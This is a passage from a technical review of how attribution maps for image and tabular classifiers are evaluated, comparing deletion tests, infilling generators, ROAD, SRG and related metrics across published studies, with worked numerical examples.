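Suppose two features each follow a standard normal distribution with a correlation of 0.9, and the model returns the first one, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$. For the input (1, 1), the correct average of $x_1$ given $x_2 = 1$ is 0.9, so deleting $x_1$ should lower the output by 0.1 on average. A generator that has learned a correlation of only 0.5 fills in an average of 0.5, so the measured fall is 0.5, five times the correct value. A marginal imputer ignores the correlation and fills in an average of 0, so the fall is 1.

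In *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values and When to Use Them*, Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2023) ran this kind of comparison on a larger scale. Some of their methods draw replacements, either from the training data or from a fitted distribution. Others use no replacements at all and train a regression model to predict the output $f(x)$ from the kept features. This works because the conditional average is the prediction with the smallest expected squared error:

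$$\mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid x_S] = \arg\min_{c}\; \mathbb{E}\big[(f(x) - c)^2 \mid x_S\big]$$

The most accurate Shapley values came from methods that assumed the correct distribution or one close to it. When the distribution is unknown, Olsen and colleagues recommend either a flexible generative model or a regression model similar in form to the model being explained.

In *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, Olsen and Christensen (2026) repeated the most difficult of these experiments. They drew eight features from a normal distribution in which neighbouring features had a correlation of 0, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9. The response combined cosine terms with interactions between pairs of features. They fitted a model to 1,000 examples, explained its predictions for another 250, and measured the average absolute difference between the estimated and true Shapley values.

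Methods that assumed normal or nearly normal data were the most accurate, but they became notably worse when Olsen and Christensen replaced the normal distribution with the Burr distribution. The model and the task were of the same kind, but the imputer's assumption no longer matched the data. This fits with what Yi and colleagues found in photographs, where a conditional Gaussian describes the pixels poorly and a neural network did better.

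Deletion tests depend on the same conditional averages, so they have the same problem, but the error sizes measured for Shapley values don't apply to them. With eight features, a Shapley value combines estimates for 254 partial sets of features, and errors in different sets may partly cancel. A deletion curve uses only seven of those sets, one for each step between the complete input and the empty one. Maps that order the features differently use different sets, so the generator's errors may affect one map more than another. But errors that affect all maps equally don't matter if the test only ranks the maps. Eight features are also far fewer than the roughly 150,000 values in a standard ImageNet input, and the simulations assume that the conditional average is the right target.

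A tester could also use regression in a deletion test, training one model to predict the classifier's output from whatever pixels remain. This would avoid generated image content and random draws, but the score would depend on how well the regression model had learned to imitate the classifier.

### One sample or many

Even with a perfect generator, the tester must decide how many fills to draw. Suppose a classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.6, and the tester removes a region. Half of the possible fills raise the output to 0.9 and half lower it to 0.3. If the tester draws one fill, the output rises or falls by 0.3, depending on chance, but over many fills it averages about 0.6, and the region seems to have no effect.

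A second region might leave the output at 0.6 whatever the fill. Its average change is also zero, although the classifier ignores this region and responds strongly to the first. The average is a correct estimate of the output without the region, but it doesn't reveal whether the classifier uses the region. The average squared change does separate the two:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x) - f(x'))^2\big] = \big(f(x) - \mu\big)^2 + \sigma^2$$

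Here $x'$ is the filled image, and $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the output over the fills. The result is 0.09 for the first region and zero for the second, so reporting the variance next to the mean would prevent this mistake.

Scores based on logarithms also depend on whether averaging comes before or after the logarithm. Yi and colleagues average the outputs first, which gives the first region a PMI of zero. Calculating a score for each fill and then averaging the scores would give (−0.58 + 1)/2 = 0.21 bits from the same outputs.

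Averaging also takes a lot of computation, because the random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of fills. In the example, the error of a single fill is typically 0.3, and reducing it to 0.03 takes 100 fills. With the RePaint settings described earlier, that requires 241,000 runs of the diffusion network for a single point on the curve.

Yi and colleagues chose eight samples per patch. They found that maps made with up to 128 samples looked the same as maps made with 1,024, and that even two samples gave almost identical maps to eight. Generating the maps for one photo still took up to half an hour on a single graphics card. Eight fills may not be enough for a deletion test, though, because a step in the test has no overlapping patches to average out the noise. In the maps, a pixel's score is the average over all the patches that contain it. If the patches move one pixel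 at a time, most pixels belong to 64 of them, so each of those pixels' scores draws on 512 fills.

Deletion tests usually use many photos, which reduces the effect of random error. If ten steps each have an independent random error of 0.3, the AUC for one photo has an error of about 0.095, but the average over 1,000 photos has an error of only 0.003. One fill per step may be enough to compare explanation methods on a large dataset, though not to judge the map of one patient's scan. Averaging over more photos doesn't remove errors that the generator makes consistently.

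Some generators avoid random error by always producing the same fill. Yi and colleagues criticise the GAN in FIDO for this, because without different samples there is nothing to average. In the dog example, such a generator would always produce a fill that gives 0.9, or always one that gives 0.3. The test would be repeatable, but the tester wouldn't know that another plausible fill reverses the result.

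### A constant is an assumption too

Supporters of infilling can reply that filling with a fixed value also assumes something about what a missing region looks like. Yi and colleagues point out that black works as an empty background in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, but that most image datasets have no uninformative colour. On this view, grey filling is a generator that always produces the same grey patch. Real regions almost never look like that, so its output is about as far as possible from the true conditional distribution.

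The reply is convincing but incomplete. A constant's assumption is simple and the same for everyone, while a generator's assumptions are spread over millions of weights. Testers can partly make up for this by looking at the fills and measuring what the generator tends to produce. For example, they could have it fill completely empty images and count the classes that the classifier recognises in them, which would show whether it produces one class, such as ducks, far too often.

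Researchers can also repeat the test with a second generator trained on different data. If a map gets the same score with both, the score is unlikely to come from the peculiarities of one generator, though both may make the same mistakes. It also helps to include fixed-value masking in the comparison. Without those results, the 33.0% accuracy that Rong and colleagues measured with their GAN would seem to result simply from removing nine tenths of a photo.

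## Whether the ranking of explanation methods depends on the replacement

The choice of replacement can change which explanation method ranks first in a deletion test. Pham and colleagues' attribution maps for text swapped ranks when the test replaced words using BERT instead of deleting them. SmoothGrad lost first place when Cohen and colleagues switched to prompted inpainting.

### How far the rankings move

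Blücher and colleagues used 40 versions of the deletion test to rank six attribution methods and a random map on 100 randomly chosen ImageNet photos. The versions combined five fillers, four patch counts (from 25 to 5,000) and two differently trained ResNet-50s. Deleting the most relevant patches first produced 17 different rankings, and deleting the least relevant first produced 23. Anyone promoting a method could therefore pick the version that ranks it highest.

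Three methods illustrate the problem. Saliency scores a pixel by the size of the model's gradient at that pixel. Integrated Gradients (IG) adds up gradients along a path from a blank reference image to the photo. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the prediction back through the network one layer at a time.

| Filler and order | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training patches, most relevant first | IG | LRP | Saliency |
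| Training patches, least relevant first | LRP | Saliency | IG |
| Diffusion, most relevant first | LRP | Saliency | IG |
| Diffusion, least relevant first | IG | LRP | Saliency |

IG goes from first to last when diffusion replaces training patches in the most-relevant-first test, and from last to first in the other test.

The counts of 17 and 23 should be read with caution, because a swap between two nearly tied methods creates a new ranking, and with 100 photos some swaps will happen by chance. Other settings varied besides the filler. Blücher and colleagues measured how closely each ranking matched the most common one, giving more weight to the top places, and tested which settings predicted the match. In the most-relevant-first test, the number of patches and the filler each had a correlation of 0.57 with the match, while the choice between the two ResNets was a weaker predictor (0.23).

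R-OMS, the average AUC of a random map, was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.79. Fillers with a high R-OMS all gave the same ranking of explanation methods when the most relevant features were removed first. With the lowest-R-OMS fillers, the random map beat established methods in both removal orders, which is a good reason to distrust tests that use those fillers.

Picard and colleagues compared more than 15 methods on over 2,000 photos and found that the Deletion ranking depended heavily on which simple filler they used. They show this in plots without counting the rankings, and a count would be hard to compare with 17 because a longer list of methods has more near-ties that can swap places. Insertion was more stable on their ResNet but somewhat less so on a vision transformer.

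### A linear model with two best maps

Picard and colleagues also prove that the best map depends on the filler even for a linear model, where nobody can blame the instability on a neural network's odd behaviour. Take a model with three weights,

$$f(x) = 3x_1 + 2x_2 + x_3,$$

and the input (1, 2, 5), which gives an output of 12. The gradient is just the weights, (3, 2, 1), so a gradient map ranks the features in the order 1, 2, 3. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives (3, 4, 5), which reverses the order.

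In a linear model, replacing feature $i$ with zero lowers the output by $w_i x_i$. Removing the features with the largest products first gives the lowest deletion curve, so gradient × input, which ranks features by this product, is optimal. Picard and colleagues show that IG, occlusion and RISE produce the same order for a linear model with a zero reference, so they are optimal too.

Their second filler adds random noise to a feature instead of replacing it. The expected output then changes by $w_i$ times the average noise, whatever the feature's value. They conclude that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which are equal in a linear model, are optimal for this filler.

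The proof has a sign error. The added noise is uniform between 0 and 1, so it raises the output on average, and the gradient order gives the highest curve instead of the lowest. The claim is correct for noise between −1 and 0. The broader point still holds, since the best order under added noise depends only on the weights, while under zero filling it also depends on the input.

The ranking of explanation methods can change even between two constant replacements. Replacing feature $i$ with a constant $r$ lowers the output by $w_i(x_i - r)$, so the best removal order depends on $r$. The table gives the output after each of the three removals, with the sum in brackets. A lower sum is better.

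| Filler | Gradient × input order | Gradient order |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 7, 3, 0 (10) | 9, 5, 0 (14) |
| Constant −2 | 5, −3, −12 (−10) | 3, −5, −12 (−14) |
| Added noise, −1 to 0 | 11.5, 10.5, 9 (31) | 10.5, 9.5, 9 (29) |
| Added noise, 0 to 1 | 12.5, 13.5, 15 (41) | 13.5, 14.5, 15 (43) |

The choice between 0 and −2 is realistic. If a model's inputs are shifted so that the dataset mean is zero, 0 is the mean colour and −2 is close to black.

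A conditional imputer could favour yet another order. Suppose it predicts each feature from the other two, and its average predictions are 0.5, 1 and 4.8. Removing feature 1, 2 or 3 then lowers the output by 1.5, 2 or 0.2 respectively, so feature 2 should be removed first, although neither map ranks it first.

Both maps are correct for the linear model, although Picard and colleagues describe it as contradicting itself. The gradient shows how sensitive the output is to each feature, and gradient × input shows how much each feature adds compared with zero. The ranking may therefore change because which features matter most depends on what they are compared with, so a change doesn't prove that one of the fillers is faulty.

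### Subtracting one curve from the other

Blücher and colleagues propose a score that should depend less on the filler. They start from the gain over a random map in each removal order:

$$\text{MRG} = \text{R-OMS} - \text{AUC}_{\text{MoRF}}, \qquad \text{LRG} = \text{AUC}_{\text{LeRF}} - \text{R-OMS}$$

Adding the two gains cancels the random baseline and leaves the symmetric relevance gain:

$$\text{SRG} = \text{AUC}_{\text{LeRF}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{MoRF}}$$

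Suppose that with grey filling, a random map scores 0.20, and a real map scores 0.10 when the most relevant features are deleted first and 0.55 when the least relevant are deleted first. The real map's gains over the random map are then 0.10 and 0.35. With diffusion filling, suppose the random map scores 0.50 and the real map scores 0.20 and 0.65, so the gains are 0.30 and 0.15. The SRG, which is the sum of the two gains, is 0.45 with both fillers.

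Rankings become more stable because the scores from the two removal orders are added. Cancelling the baseline can't achieve this alone, since subtracting the same value from every method's score leaves their order unchanged. AUCs lie between 0 and 1, so a most-relevant-first gain can't exceed R-OMS and a least-relevant-first gain can't exceed 1 − R-OMS. When the baseline is low, the most-relevant-first scores fall in a narrow range where small errors can reorder them, while the least-relevant-first scores can vary more widely. The reverse is true when the baseline is high. The sum mostly follows whichever test separates the methods better.

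The data fit this account. The spread between methods had a correlation of 0.88 with R-OMS in the most-relevant-first test and −0.92 in the other test. Across the 40 versions, LRP's two gains had standard deviations of about 0.10 and 0.11, but the standard deviation of its SRG was only 0.02. The two gains must therefore have moved in almost exactly opposite directions, and the published variances imply a correlation of about −0.98 between them.

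This may also explain an apparent conflict between the two studies. Insertion with a given filler is the same measurement as least-relevant-first deletion. Picard and colleagues found it the more stable test, while Blücher and colleagues found slightly more rankings with it. But Picard and colleagues used only simple fillers, which tend to have a low random baseline, so Insertion scores can differ more between methods. They suggest instead that Insertion rewards maps that quickly make the input familiar to the model. Both effects could contribute.

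With SRG, the 40 versions gave only 7 rankings, and the remaining disagreements were between neighbouring methods near the bottom. Blücher and colleagues conclude that testers don't need an expensive diffusion model, since SRG with a cheap filler gives much the same result as a most-relevant-first test with diffusion. Their scores for the gradient-based methods and LRP support this:

| Method | SRG, classical inpainting | MRG, diffusion |
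|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| Saliency, averaged over noisy copies | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Saliency | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| IG | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| IG, averaged over noisy copies | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Gradient × input | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The order of the explanation methods is identical. Generative infilling and classical inpainting both use the surrounding pixels, so they could share a bias, but the 7 rankings also cover mean filling and training patches, which don't use the image.

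Picard and colleagues tried SRG with 12 methods and ten simple fillers and found that the ranking still depended on the filler. In an appendix they call SRG as unstable as Deletion and Insertion, but in the main text they say only that its stability doesn't hold entirely. They suspect that the other study lacked fillers that remove a lot of information. Again they give plots but no counts or correlations, so it's hard to tell whether SRG didn't help at all or just helped less than it had before.

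The linear model shows that SRG can't always correct for the choice of filler. With zero filling, the gradient × input order has a sum of 10 when the tester removes the most relevant features first and 14 when the tester removes the least relevant first, so the difference is 4. The gradient order is the reverse, so its difference is −4. With a constant of −2, the difference is −4 for gradient × input and 4 for the gradient. SRG corrects for a filler that lowers or raises every curve, but it can't correct for a change in what the features are compared with.

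### Agreement between the two removal orders

Rong and colleagues used a different kind of consistency to support ROAD. They kept the filler fixed and checked whether deleting the most relevant features first ranked explanation methods in the same order as deleting the least relevant first. They cite earlier work by Tomsett and colleagues that found very little agreement among tests that don't retrain the classifier.

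They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. For $n$ methods whose ranks differ by $d_i$, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

The ROAD paper compared IG with three versions that average it over noisy copies of the image in different ways. With a fixed filler and retraining, most-relevant-first deletion ranked them IG, VarGrad, squared SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad. Least-relevant-first deletion ranked them SmoothGrad, IG, squared SmoothGrad, VarGrad. The ranks differ by 1, 2, 0 and 3, so Spearman's rank correlation is $\rho = 1 - 6 \times 14/60 = -0.4$. With noisy linear imputation, which is ROAD's interpolation from neighbouring pixels, both deletion orders ranked them SmoothGrad, IG, squared SmoothGrad, VarGrad. Changing the filler therefore moved SmoothGrad from last to first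 in the most-relevant-first test.

These are the correlations for all eight methods on CIFAR-10:

| Rankings compared | Fixed value | Noisy linear |
|---|---|---|
| Two removal orders, original classifier | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| Two removal orders, retrained classifier | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Original and retrained, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| Original and retrained, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

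The last two rows are the basis for ROAD's claim that retraining is unnecessary, which saves about 99% of the computing time.

Rong and colleagues suggest that mask leakage caused much of the inconsistency. But leakage is mainly a problem when the classifier is retrained, and the two rankings also went from unrelated to fairly similar when the original classifier was used. With the original classifier, the improvement more likely comes from interpolation distorting predictions less, or from the content it restores.

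A correlation of 0.58 leaves considerable disagreement, but Rong and colleagues doubt that perfect agreement would be desirable, because one method might be particularly good at finding irrelevant pixels and another at finding the most important ones.

### Other classifiers and other photos

*On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested eight attribution methods on 13 combinations of six convolutional networks and four image datasets, including satellite images and photos of food. Testing each combination with both removal orders gave 26 test cases.

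Using ordinary feature ablation, they found strong rank correlations, which they define as above 0.8, in 2 of 18 comparisons between classifiers, 5 of 18 between datasets and none of 9 between removal orders. The rankings barely changed between later checkpoints of the same training run, so the disagreements are probably not just random noise.

Duan and colleagues then repeated four of the cases with ROAD, using both removal orders for a ResNet-18 on satellite images and an Inception-v4 on food images. None of the correlations was strong, and they conclude that ROAD does no better than simple baselines when the models and datasets vary.

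This is weaker evidence against ROAD than it sounds. The four cases make six pairs, and only two differ in removal order alone, which is the comparison Rong and colleagues made. The other four differ in both classifier and dataset. Two classifiers may use different evidence, so a method could describe one well and the other badly, and a good test should then rank it differently for each. The threshold also matters, because Rong and colleagues' own values of 0.58 and 0.61 would not count as strong.

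In the ROAD tests on the food photos, reported in the supplement to *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, LRP came first in one removal order and last in the other. For several methods, including gradient × input, IG and DeepLift (which compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a reference input), accuracy fell faster when the least relevant pixels were removed first than when the most relevant were, so reversing these methods' pixel rankings would improve their scores.

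Duan and colleagues treat this as a fault in ROAD, but the maps could also be at fault. These methods give negative scores to pixels that count against the class, and some of those pixels may lie on the object. Removing the "least relevant" pixels would then remove part of the object.

The same three methods lead the paper's overall leaderboard, Meta-Rank, which uses ordinary ablation. Meta-Rank scores methods by how often each one beats each of the others across the 26 cases. If one method beats another in 20 cases and loses in 6, their scores should differ by about ln(20/6) = 1.2, and solving all these equations together gives the final scores. Gradient × input comes first with 2.32, followed by IG with 2.07 and DeepLift with 1.08. For a linear model and a zero reference, all three give the order that is optimal with zero filling, so the ablation may favour them.

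Four methods appear in both this leaderboard and Blücher and colleagues' SRG table. Blücher and colleagues rank them LRP, saliency, IG, gradient × input, and Duan and colleagues rank them in exactly the reverse order. The studies differ in too many ways to attribute the reversal to the filler alone. In particular, Blücher and colleagues averaged pixel scores within patches, where positive and negative scores cancel. When they dropped the signs, gradient × input's score rose from 0.05 to 0.19. But each study presents its ranking as holding across many settings, so someone who read only one would think the question more settled than it is.

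### Blurring a map can improve its score

Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that retraining tests give blurry maps better scores. They smoothed finished maps with one of two standard filters, without using the image or the classifier. They compared the scores of the smoothed and original maps for three datasets, nine kinds of map and three removal rates, for a total of 81 comparisons per filter.

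| Test | Gaussian blur scored better | Max-pooling scored better |
|---|---|---|
| Remove-and-retrain (ROAR) | 76 of 81 | 74 of 81 |
| ROAD | 78 of 81 | 76 of 81 |

The table counts only the direction of each difference, and some differences were small. The pattern is still hard to dismiss.

Song and colleagues argue from the data processing inequality, a result in information theory. If $A$ is a map, $\tilde A$ its blurred version, $X$ the image and $Z$ stands for the classifier and attribution method that produced the map, then

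$$I(Z; \tilde A \mid X) \le I(Z; A \mid X).$$

Blurring can't add information about the classifier, so a better score after blurring can't mean that the map has more of it.

They also construct an extreme case in which an image has two independent pixels, each 0 or 1, and the first pixel is the label. A map picks one of the two pixels according to $Z$, and the test sets that pixel to zero. A retrained classifier can still reach 75% accuracy. If the map instead always picks the first pixel, accuracy drops to 50%, which counts as a better score even though this map does not depend on $Z$.

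The shape of the removed region probably explains much of the effect. Song and colleagues removed half of each bird photo, either as scattered random pixels or as one random rectangle. Neither pattern depended on the classifier. Retrained classifiers were right 71% of the time with the scattered pixels missing and 28% with the rectangle missing. Most of what a scattered pixel contained can be inferred from its neighbours, but the middle of a large block can't.

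Song and colleagues' finding means that a method can rank higher by producing smoother maps, without representing the classifier any more accurately. It doesn't prove that blurred maps are worse explanations. Raw gradients are noisy, and averaging nearby scores may give a better idea of which region matters, though Song and colleagues don't present blurring as a better way to explain a classifier.

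### What agreement can prove

If two tests rank methods in the same order, both may be measuring faithfulness, or both may have the same bias. For example, a test that ignored the classifier and ranked maps by smoothness would give the same ranking with every filler, dataset and removal order, but it would not measure faithfulness.

ROAD's strongest correlations, 0.84 and 0.94, are between tests with and without retraining that use the same interpolation. Song and colleagues found that smoother maps score better in both ROAR and ROAD, so smoothness may explain some of the agreement.

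Agreement between the two removal orders likewise doesn't show that a ranking is independent of the filler. In the linear model, the two orders agree perfectly with either filler, but gradient × input ranks best with zero filling and the gradient ranks best with a constant of −2.

Agreement between tests is more convincing when their biases are opposite. Most-relevant-first deletion with small grey squares tends to score scattered maps too high, while infilling tends to score them too low. If a map ranks first with both fillers, its shape is unlikely to be the reason. SRG's stability across mean filling and diffusion is therefore better evidence than agreement between two tests that both interpolate, though all five fillers could still share a bias.

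### Looking for the best possible order

Wang and Wang (2024), in *Benchmarking Deletion Metrics with the Principled Explanations*, object to judging a deletion test by how it ranks popular attribution methods. This is circular, because the test is supposed to evaluate those methods. The choice of methods can also change how much the filler seems to matter. In their example, zeros and blur give completely different scores for gradient and IG maps, which are pixel-level, but fairly similar ones for Grad-CAM, whose maps are smooth. A study that included only smooth maps could therefore conclude that the filler hardly matters.

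Wang and Wang therefore search for the removal order that gets the best score, without using any attribution method. Their framework, TRACE, solves

$$\min_{\tau}\; \sum_{k} f\big(x_{\tau[:k]}\big),$$

where $\tau$ is an order of the patches and $x_{\tau[:k]}$ is the image with only the $k$ lowest-ranked patches kept. Trying every order is impossible, since even a 7 × 7 grid has about $6 \times 10^{62}$ of them. They prove that the problem is NP-hard, so no fast exact method is likely to exist.

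Wang and Wang use two approximations. The greedy version removes whichever patch lowers the output most, then repeats this with the remaining patches. The other uses simulated annealing, which repeatedly swaps two patches in the order and sometimes accepts a worse result to avoid getting stuck at a local optimum. They report that even the greedy version scores far better than existing attribution methods.

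They use these orders to compare settings of the test, including the filler (zeros, the mean or blur) and the patch size. They find that larger patches greatly reduce the problem of strange inputs but make the map coarser.

A search of this kind doesn't depend on a particular set of methods, but it still depends on the filler. In the linear model, it would return opposite orders for zero and −2. With a real classifier and grey squares, it might find the order in which the squares look most like a maze. That order would get the best possible score on the test but would be a poor guide to what the classifier had used in the original photo.

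One check would be to find the best order with one filler and score it with another. An order that exploits the look of grey squares should lose most of its advantage when a generator fills the holes. It is practical to score one finished order this way, but not to search for the best order with a diffusion model. On a 7 × 7 grid, a greedy search needs 49 + 48 + … + 1 = 1,225 filled images. RePaint needs 2,410 network runs per image, so the search would take almost three million runs for a single photo, even with only one fill per image.
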